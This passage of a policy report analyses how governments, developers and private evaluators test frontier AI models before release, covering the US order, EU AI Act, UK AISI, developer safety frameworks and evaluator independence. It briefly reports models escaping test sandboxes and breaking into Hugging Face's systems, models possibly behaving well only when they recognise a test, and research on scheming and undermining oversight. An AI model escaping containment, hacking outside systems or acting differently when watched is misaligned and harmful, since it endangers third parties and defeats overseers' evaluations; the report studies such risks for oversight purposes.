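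The benchmarks also cover only cyber abilities. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but a model that gave expert help with a pathogen would not become a covered frontier model under the order if it was poor at hacking.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, before the public release that news reports often give as the end point. This gives officials a chance to see a model before any outside company does. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. BGR says some industry officials had pushed for a maximum of 14 days.

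The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits what officials can do under that section, but they keep the powers they already have, because another section says that the order does not impair any department's legal authority. Later in June the Commerce Department used export controls, which don't depend on the order, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A company that felt the government had broken its promise not to license models couldn't enforce the order in court, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights.

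The order does not penalize companies that stay out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that these companies might still find it harder to win government contracts or to get early access to other developers' models as trusted partners. This could give companies that sell to the government a strong reason to volunteer.

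### How voluntary is the American system?

The government was influencing releases before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. But OpenAI also said that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved the release of Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

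In July CNBC reported that the arrangement was spreading. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said the government was choosing which organisations could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves through their cyber defence programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* that the White House called participation voluntary.

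The denial and the report don't quite contradict each other. The official denied approving releases, while CNBC's sources described the choice of early customers, on which the order directs officials to collaborate with developers. The dispute is over whether a company could refuse. OpenAI's public statement in June is better evidence on this than the anonymous sources. It shows that a leading developer accepted a restriction it disliked, even though the request apparently had no legal force. The government had just forced Anthropic to take two models offline, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing might hurt it.

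Outsiders have struggled to learn the rules. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty among companies that wanted to become trusted partners. An unpublished framework can still affect when a model comes out and who gets it, but a British official would have no published standard for checking whether a test result had led to a restriction.

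On 29 September the heads of leading technology companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which lets firms pick their own evaluators. They promised to keep strong internal controls over their models and have external auditors check that the controls work. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and TechSpot found no mention of penalties for breaking it. Trump also announced a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. A demand for incident reporting followed on 9 October. Incident reports can help officials understand a model that has already caused trouble, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

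The pact could increase the amount of outside testing. But it doesn't give the government's own centre a right to see any model.

### Who controls the American centre?

The centre's mandate already gives it interests of its own. It must guard against foreign regulation of American technology and, according to NIST, help to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. It also assesses the state of international competition and compares American systems with those of adversaries. A tester with these duties may find it easier to publish a report that a Chinese model is weak or insecure than one that would give European regulators a reason to restrict an American model.

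This makes some of its findings more doubtful than others. If the centre reported a serious flaw in a leading American model, foreign officials would have good reason to believe it, because the finding would go against the centre's mandate. They should be more cautious about a clean result for an American model or a poor one for a Chinese competitor, but they could check much of what the centre said about a Chinese open-weight model by downloading and testing it themselves.

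Political control became more direct during 2026. The Information reported, according to Reuters, that around April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. Under the plan reported in October, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions about AI.

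Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult the holders of both these White House posts before deciding which models are covered. If The Information's report is right, the same two men oversee a testing centre and advise on whether a model crosses the government's threshold. They could ask for particular tests, hear the results first and influence what the centre publishes. Nobody has shown that they have changed a result, but the centre has no legal protection that would stop them.

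The move could have benefits, because staff who work near the president's advisers are more likely to have a warning heard than staff in a standards agency. Reuters noted that the centre has a role in the government's pre-deployment testing framework, even though the order doesn't name it. So the centre's findings might carry more weight in decisions just as it loses organisational independence from politicians. That would leave a foreign government worse off, because it needs to trust the findings and has no say in the American decision.

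### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to test on developers, and no European institute has to repeat their tests. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as Latham & Watkins explain. The developer of such a model must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, try to make it fail, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

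Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Its AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough to show whether a developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and require access to it, including its source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that ignores such a request, or refuses access, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

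Even these powers may not guarantee a test before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold, or of knowing that it will, so officials should often hear about a model early. It is less clear that they could insist on examining it then. If they couldn't, officials under the strongest of the three systems would have no more right to a pre-deployment evaluation than AISI does, although they could act much more forcefully after release.

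The Commission also needs people to do the testing. In 2025 it sought outside contractors to help it assess dangerous abilities, and the Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts must be competent, objective and independent of any AI provider, but the Act doesn't require them to be independent of governments. Someone from AISI or its American counterpart might therefore count as independent under the Act, even though both institutes answer to politicians outside the EU.

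A foreign institute's findings can also reach the Commission less formally. A scientific panel of experts advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. If AISI published evidence that a model could attack power stations, the panel could cite that evidence in an alert, and the office could then open its own evaluation, though it wouldn't have to. The Act does not make a foreign institute's report a substitute for the Commission's own assessment, and a developer facing a withdrawal would challenge a decision based on tests the Commission had not checked.

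### Should findings have legal force?

Those who want findings to remain advisory worry that companies would otherwise be less open with institutes. Companies share helpful-only models and internal test results with AISI. If that material could become evidence for a ban, their lawyers would advise them to hand over as little as possible, and the institute might know less even though it had more authority.

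Parliament could give AISI a right of access without letting its findings decide whether a model is released. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a similar role in aviation. It can compel an airline to produce evidence after a crash, but it can't ground aircraft, its recommendations aren't binding, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can leave a country out of its launch, while an airline can't avoid an investigation by flying somewhere else.

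Reynolds's case for keeping the system voluntary rests on that possibility. Britain has no frontier developer of comparable size, and officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Companies want British customers, and they already obey foreign laws to reach markets they value.

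How much access Britain would lose is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' commercial priorities. If AI regulation accounted for the whole gap between the UK and the EU, it would have affected about four releases in a hundred. That might be tolerable for most software, but it would be serious if the four included the best tools for finding security flaws.

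The voluntary system hasn't kept AISI's access safe either. In September the US government threatened that access, even though Britain had no testing law for companies to resent. A British law might not have helped much, because Parliament can't make an American company hand over a model that the US government wants it to withhold. Parliament could only ban the company from selling the model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Ministers would then have to be willing to go without the model, and Reynolds's remarks suggest that they aren't.

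Supporters of the advisory approach also stress speed. A legally binding result needs published standards, a chance for the developer to respond and some form of appeal, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time that process ended. Delay also harms people, because defenders who have to wait for tools that find flaws will patch their systems later. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

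But the present system is fast partly because testers get so little time, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A law that guaranteed testers two or three weeks would slow some releases and make the results much better. Defenders would lose less if vetted security teams could use the model while testing continued, much as the American order envisages for trusted partners.

The Commons committee argues for legal force on the grounds that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Under the advisory system, the company decides, although most of the people exposed to the risk have no part in the decision. A legal duty would also reach developers that never volunteered for testing, and those developers may need testing most.

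The US government restricted GPT-5.6 Sol even without a legal process, through a request with no published standard and no obvious means of appeal. A statute could require officials to state what they had found, how long a restriction would last and how a company could contest it. Companies that dislike regulation might prefer such a statute to guessing what the White House wants.

The best argument against giving findings legal force is that people would have more reason to pressure the testers. At present, a minister who dislikes one of AISI's findings can ignore it. If the finding automatically stopped a launch, the minister would have a reason to get it changed, and so would a developer with billions of dollars at stake. The American centre would be badly placed to resist, and AISI, which also answers to ministers, might not do much better. A government that wants to attach consequences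 to findings should therefore first protect the testers, for example with fixed terms for their directors and a duty to publish results within a set time.

A law could require action on serious warnings without giving any weight to clean results. If AISI found a universal jailbreak, for instance, the developer might have to fix it or explain publicly why it was launching anyway, and a minister might have a week to decide whether to intervene. But if only bad results had consequences, a developer would benefit from making the tests as weak as it could. The law would therefore have to specify what developers must hand over to testers, and for how long, before it attached penalties to findings.

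## How do developers weigh an institute's findings against other tests?

British and American law let developers decide how much weight to give an institute's findings, so that weight depends mostly on company policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for handling models that might be dangerous. All three leave the decision to people inside the company, who may give AISI's result as much weight as their own tests or set it aside.

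### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, make the release decision. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, they judge whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and what that means for deployment. Their main evidence is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers all of Anthropic's released models together. The report must describe the safeguards and give the results of evaluations, including outside ones "as appropriate". So the two executives should see an institute's result if there is one, but they don't have to obtain one.

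Developers sometimes can't decide alone. Anthropic might conclude that the whole industry's models pose a high risk, but go ahead largely because its own model adds little to that risk. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must also approve.

The policy also provides for outside experts to review the Risk Report. It requires a full review only if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon wouldn't trigger the requirement, however much Anthropic redacted, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

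The timing limits what a reviewer can achieve. The two executives approve the report and send it to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers get it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their comments could arrive five weeks after the executives approved the report. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board sees the report, but it hasn't promised to.

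According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it remains free to pause in other circumstances. But a finding that would once have required Anthropic to pause may now leave the decision to the company, depending on how close its competitors are.

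OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, testing the model further or strengthening its protections. The company's leaders then make the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" model needs such safeguards even during development.

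Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, a model goes through automated tests before deployment that indicate whether it may have reached a new level of risk. To check those results, OpenAI also considers red-teaming by human experts and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input, so an institute's finding is an optional check on the company's own results.

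One of OpenAI's principles should nevertheless help an institute that finds a dangerous ability OpenAI's own tests missed. The company treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If AISI got a model through a hacking exercise and OpenAI's own testers couldn't, OpenAI would have to accept AISI's result to be consistent with its own reasoning.

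Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies levels of ability at which a model may need extra protection. Before the company deploys such a model broadly, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the company is managing the risks adequately. Outside parties take part "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. A critical review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new governance section as thin and the whole framework as still dependent on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

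An outside finding can therefore delay or stop a release at these companies only if it convinces the people in charge or a government steps in.

### What outside tests have changed

Company policies give little information about how often that happens. Actual releases are better evidence, though developers describe them unevenly. OpenAI named the outside testers of its o3 model in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), which collects companies' answers to a safety questionnaire. It described how it handled gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In *Scheming research*, the private evaluator Apollo Research lists the assessments it has contributed to system cards. AISI's own reports cover the rest.

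| Release | Outside testers include | Version and time | Who reported the result | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | British and American institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; little time for METR | OpenAI, "where possible and relevant"; METR also commented | None |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Private assessors | OpenAI's methods and results, over several weeks | OpenAI | Advice on methods; no known delay |
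| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | AISI | An early checkpoint, later a newer one | AISI | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June–July 2026 | Apollo Research | The model, compared with pre-release checkpoints | Apollo Research, for OpenAI's system card | First limited to approved customers, at the US government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | 11 completed runs of Zero Energy | AISI, in December | Stronger safeguards, after OpenAI's own tests |
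| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI | Pre-release version, four days | AISI, two weeks after launch | Tighter limits on cyber help, cause unclear |

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a developer strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had warned that the model might reach the Critical level for cyber security, and promised to test it with government agencies and selected safety organisations. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, which required stronger safeguards. It said it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations since the warning. AISI published its support for the rating three months later, confirming a decision OpenAI had already made. AISI may have told OpenAI something useful in private before then, but there is no public evidence that it did.

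In the clearest case of a restricted launch, OpenAI limited the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol because the White House asked it to. Apollo Research had tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, but no public evidence connects those tests with the restriction.

In August, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). An unreleased model had reached outside systems during one of the company's own hacking tests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI stopped because of a real accident in its own laboratory, which is harder to dispute than a score on an outsider's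 test.

The table shows no change for the other three releases, but it may understate what the testers achieved. Developers have presumably fixed some of the vulnerabilities AISI found without publicly crediting it, and outsiders may see less evidence of a private warning the more useful it was.

METR complained that it had less time to test o3 than it had for an earlier model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety. The launch went ahead, and no independent party ruled on whether METR had enough time.

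OpenAI's staff tried to train gpt-oss further until it reached the High level in biology or hacking, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Repeating this work would have taken so many resources that OpenAI instead asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and recommend improvements.

Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but it depends on the developer's own data. It would probably miss an attack that neither OpenAI nor the reviewers had thought of. Missing an attack matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The cost of repeating the tests is therefore easiest to justify for a release like this one.

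### How private evaluators differ from institutes

Private evaluators have different weaknesses from government institutes. Unlike the institutes, some of them may lose a client when they report something a developer dislikes. METR asks the public for donations, but Irregular has tested models for several developers, presumably for a fee. Apollo Research also markets a monitoring product called Watcher, which an AI company might buy.

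Anthropic tries to deal with this through its rules for choosing reviewers. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it shouldn't be one whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". Because of the word "entirely", a firm that earned most of its income from Anthropic's competitors might still qualify, although it would have reason to avoid findings that alarm the industry.

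Private evaluators have sometimes seen more than an institute would in a short test before launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR also learned how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of tying it to launches, so it need not finish by a release date.

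In return, METR gave the companies some control over what it published. It wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A company could use this right to protect a trade secret or to withhold an embarrassing fact, and readers can't easily tell which. AISI publishes under its own name, and no developer is known to have a veto over its reports, but it also has to protect confidential information if it wants companies to keep sharing it.

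An institute's findings on weapons add something that other testers can't supply, however well those testers are paid and treated. OpenAI's governance framework acknowledges that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons "outside of a classified context". A government tester with security clearance can compare a model's answers with classified information and see whether they would help someone build a weapon. A private evaluator without clearance might mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one, or the reverse.

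All these organisations, including AISI, recruit from a small pool of specialists. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company, or a close personal relationship with one of its employees, from conducting reviews or supervising reviewers. It defines close relationships as family, romantic partners and people who live together, so the rule does not exclude former colleagues or friends.

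### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms with much the same access as employees. Apollo Research had been arguing for this. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before launch comes too late, because a model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester who receives only the finished model can't examine. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

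The incident behind OpenAI's August pause supports this argument. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that during internal tests, models with reduced safeguards got round the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though they had no instructions to attack it. An institute that received the finished model some weeks later might have measured its hacking ability accurately, but it couldn't have prevented the break-in.

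OpenAI began its first embedded assessments on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The protocols cover the scope of the work, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

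Four months is about thirty times as long as AISI had for its hardest test of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the evaluators will have "scoped" access, within limits they agree with OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but noted that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September.

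Working inside a company makes an evaluator better informed but easier to influence. Apollo Research has already worked with OpenAI to test OpenAI's training methods against scheming, so some of Apollo's staff may now be judging techniques they helped to study. They will also spend months sitting near the people whose work they criticise, and may hope for a second contract. Government evaluators in London face less social pressure, but they hear fewer of the internal conversations that would help them decide where to look.

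Yang reported in *OpenAI新举措* that Anthropic announced in September it would bring in staff from Accenture, the consulting firm, as evaluators. Accenture has many other clients, so it doesn't depend on one AI company for its survival, but it may have to work harder to show that it knows as much about misbehaving models as METR or Apollo Research.

More access also gives evaluators more to protect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer may hesitate to hand over an unreleased model because of risks like these, not because it has something to hide.

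### One supplier behind three incidents

Several developers have relied on the same private tester, Irregular. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that agents escaped their test environments in 2026 and reached other people's systems, and that Irregular ran the environments behind three of the companies' disclosures, including Anthropic's and Meta's. One of Irregular's mistakes was the accidental internet connection that OpenAI disclosed. The firm tested o3 in 2025 under its former name, Pattern Labs.

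If one supplier did the outside hacking tests cited by three companies, a single mistake in how it builds its environments could affect every result, though a reader might assume that three sets of testers had checked the models. For example, if an accidental internet connection let each model look up the answer to a hard step, the models' absolute scores would be too high, although their ranking might still be right because they all had the same help. Companies' safety thresholds depend on absolute scores, so a developer might impose restrictions its model didn't need. A different mistake, such as a broken tool, could make every model look safer than it was.

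Government testing does not rule out accidents. AISI's incident in July had partly different causes, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. But Scientific American reported that AISI had also misconfigured some of the prompts and had no purpose-built system for watching the evaluation live. In August, METR said an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

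The mistakes had different causes, which suggests that AISI and Irregular made them separately. A developer that uses both therefore probably gets more information than one that uses Irregular twice. OpenAI has since promised to recommend security controls to its outside testers. That should prevent some accidents, but if every tester adopts the same developer's set-up, they may all share the set-up's faults.

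### Choosing evaluators and quoting them

A developer can make outside testing look more reassuring than it is without saying anything false. It can choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or request tests for a danger it knows the model doesn't pose. It can also provide an early version of the model, allow four days for testing, and summarize the result in a sentence it writes itself.

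Quoting only some test results can conceal a serious flaw. Suppose a model has such a flaw and each of four evaluators has a one-in-four chance of missing it. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 68% chance that at least one will give the model a clean report. A developer that hired all four and quoted only the most favourable result would therefore usually have a clean report to publish, even though, on average, three of the four would find the flaw.

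OpenAI says it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", which lets the company decide what is relevant. This doesn't show that it has ever withheld a finding, and system cards sometimes include unwelcome ones. But a reader who sees only the results a company selected can't tell how many it left out.

One remedy is to agree beforehand on what the evaluator will check. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September. The company would make specific safety claims about a model, giving the conditions each claim covers and the assumptions behind it, and assessors would examine whether the evidence supported them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' claims and report publicly. A company would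 find it hard to quote only the favourable findings if it had to publish all its claims before the tests and the evaluator's verdict on each afterwards. It could still make only modest claims that were certain to pass, so the evaluator should be able to say that an important claim is missing.

Minimum terms of access would address short or superficial tests. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A standard might therefore guarantee evaluators access to the launch version and a version without safeguards, and a fixed number of weeks for testing. If a company allowed less, the evaluator could at least say so. Apollo Research secured that right in its agreement with OpenAI, which lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This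 modest concession helps readers judge how much weight to give a clean result.

Anthropic's policy lets reviewers of its Risk Reports publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic behaved during the review, as long as they keep confidential information secret. OpenAI's more cautious principles would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them ask for redactions.

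Publication rights and access terms don't stop a company from picking a friendly evaluator. Accreditation might, if an outside body certified which evaluators were competent and free of conflicts of interest, and perhaps assigned one to each release. For the long run, Anthropic has recommended a stronger role for third parties, which would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. The September pact between American companies and the White House instead lets the companies choose their evaluators. If accreditation requirements are so strict that only two evaluators meet them, the industry will again depend on very few suppliers.

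OpenAI has called on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. An institute could accredit the independent assessors, since it knows the work and isn't competing for contracts. Britain's AISI would be a more natural choice than its American counterpart, whose duty to promote American technology would make foreign governments doubt its list of accredited assessors. But American developers may not accept a British list.

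### When secrecy is justified

Developers can fairly object to demands for full publication, because the details of a jailbreak help attackers until someone fixes the safeguard. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly, and OpenAI's request for the same treatment is reasonable. Developers may also need to protect their customers' privacy, their training methods, or information they cannot legally release.

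These reasons justify temporarily hiding how an attack works, but they rarely justify hiding that a tester found one, how serious it was, or whether the developer fixed it before launch. An evaluator could publish those facts on launch day without helping an attacker much, and publish the details once the fix had worked for a while. Even those facts can be dangerous if criminals learn from them that a particular model is worth attacking, but in that case the developer should probably not be launching it yet.

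Anthropic has a sensible procedure for the remaining cases. It commits to disclosing that each redaction in a Risk Report exists, usually with a brief reason. When it commissions an external review, an outside reviewer sees an almost complete version and publishes an opinion on whether the redactions were fair and whether they hid anything material to a disagreement. The public still doesn't see the redacted material, but it no longer has to take the company's word that there was a good reason to withhold it. An institute could review redactions in the same way for any developer.

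### When the tests disagree

There doesn't seem to be a public case in which an institute and a developer reached opposite conclusions about an unreleased model and then settled the dispute openly. The closest case is the June dispute over Fable 5, in which a report by Amazon played a part. AISI and OpenAI agreed about the Astra models. METR complained about the time it was allowed for testing o3, and neither side could show what a longer test would have found.

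The absence of public disputes is hard to interpret. Institutes and developers may usually agree, particularly if the institute learns from the developer how to get the model to perform at its best. Developers may fix problems as soon as they hear of them, before a dispute arises. Or both sides may keep their disputes confidential, the institute because it wants access to the next model and the developer because it wants to avoid publicity.

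Some disagreements would be easy to settle. If AISI broke a safeguard that the company thought was sound, they could repeat the attack on the launch version and see whether it still worked. If they disagreed about what a model can do, the higher score should normally count for more, once both sides had read the transcripts together and ruled out cheating.

Further testing can't settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. AISI might consider a 5% chance of a successful jailbreak each month too high, while the company considers it tolerable given what defenders would gain from the model. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a procedure for resolving disputes, but AISI isn't one of those assessors. Anthropic asks the external reviewers of its Risk Reports to publish any disagreement with its main claims, along with their reasons. The company would still get its way,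 but outsiders would know about the disagreement.

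## If two institutes agree, how much more do we know?

Officials will probably see testers agree more often than openly disagree. Suppose AISI and the American centre both examine a model before release, and neither finds a serious flaw. The second clean report adds information only if the second institute could have caught a flaw that the first missed.

If the UK's AISI can demonstrate a universal jailbreak, a regulator doesn't need the US institute to find it too. Agreement between the two therefore matters most when neither has found anything.

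### What a second clean report is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 new models have a serious flaw. Two institutes test all 1,000. Each misses 30% of the flawed models, and neither raises any false alarms.

The first institute catches 140 of the 200 flawed models and misses 60. It gives clean reports to those 60 and to the 800 sound models. A model with one clean report therefore has a 7.0% chance of being flawed (60 out of 860).

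The second institute then tests those 860 models. Its clean reports are worth more if it finds more of the 60 hidden flaws:

| How much the second institute misses of what the first missed | Flawed models with two clean reports | Chance that a model with two clean reports is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (their misses are unrelated) | 18 | 18 ÷ 818 = 2.2% |
| 60% (their misses partly overlap) | 36 | 36 ÷ 836 = 4.3% |
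| 100% (they miss the same models) | 60 | 60 ÷ 860 = 7.0% |

If the two institutes' misses partly overlap, the second report is a little over half as useful as it would be if the misses were unrelated, and if they overlap completely, it adds nothing.

A regulator couldn't detect the overlap from each institute's overall record. In the middle row, the second institute misses 36 of the models that the first missed and 24 of those that the first caught, which makes 60 out of 200, the same 30% as before.

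A weaker tester can be more useful than a stronger one. Suppose the second tester misses half of all flawed models, independently of what the first institute misses. It would let through 30 of the 60, and the chance of a flaw would fall to 30 in 830, or 3.6%, compared with 4.3% for the more skilled institute whose misses overlapped with the first's.

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has published how often AISI or its American counterpart misses serious flaws, or how often both miss the same ones. But we can look at what the institutes share when they test a model.

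### Why institutes miss the same things

The developer may give both institutes the same defective version. In late 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Both adjusted their prompts and gave the model simple ways to recover from errors, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests. Both sets of scores were therefore probably too low, and comparing them couldn't have revealed this.

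Shared software has a similar effect. CAISI ran its 2026 agent tests on Chinese models with an agent built into Inspect, AISI's testing framework. If that agent mishandled a certain kind of command, both institutes might record a failure unrelated to the model's skill. A fault of this kind occurred in tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's agent had problems with a tool for running Python programs, and scores rose after AISI dealt with this and another fault (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

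Two institutes that use the same tasks will miss the same capabilities. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models exploit 41 flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. If both institutes relied on it, a model that was poor at attacking browsers but good at attacking factory equipment would look fairly harmless to both. Public tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is, because it may have seen the answers in training.

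Institutes' elicitation methods can overlap even when their tasks differ. In their joint tests of 2024, both institutes spent far less on each task than a person's time would have cost, and they acknowledged that their results might therefore understate what the models could do. A criminal who spent ten times as much might get a model to complete tasks that it failed in both institutes' tests.

Developers' advice about how to use a model can affect every tester's results at once. When CAISI gave mathematics tests to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. Using the developer's knowledge in this way was sensible. But if a company left a useful technique out of its briefing, by accident or on purpose, every institute that relied on the briefing would underestimate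 the model.

The model itself may cause every institute to make the same error. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, ten institutes running similar tests would all see good behaviour. In the spring of 2026, an agent inside one of AISI's sandboxes identified the institute by name. A tester with another kind of evidence, such as records of how the developer's own staff use the model, would have a better chance of noticing if the model behaved worse outside tests.

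### Two assessments of the same Chinese models

Open-weight models make it easier to compare the institutes, because neither needs the developer's permission to test a model and each can release its results separately. In July 2026 both published assessments of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. Both had also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

| | AISI | CAISI |
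|---|---|---|
| Abilities tested | Cyber only | Cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics, plus abstract reasoning for DeepSeek |
| Main cyber tests | 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and simulated company networks | ExploitBench for GLM-5.2, and a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges for both models |
| Limits per attempt | 2.5 million tokens on short tasks, 100 million on networks | 1 million "weighted" tokens on capture-the-flag challenges, 300 messages on ExploitBench |
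| Closed model with similar cyber ability to GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on networks | Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2's lag | 4 to 7 months on cyber | About 4 months on cyber and 6 overall, going by release dates |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag | 5 months on short tasks, longer on networks | About 8 months overall |

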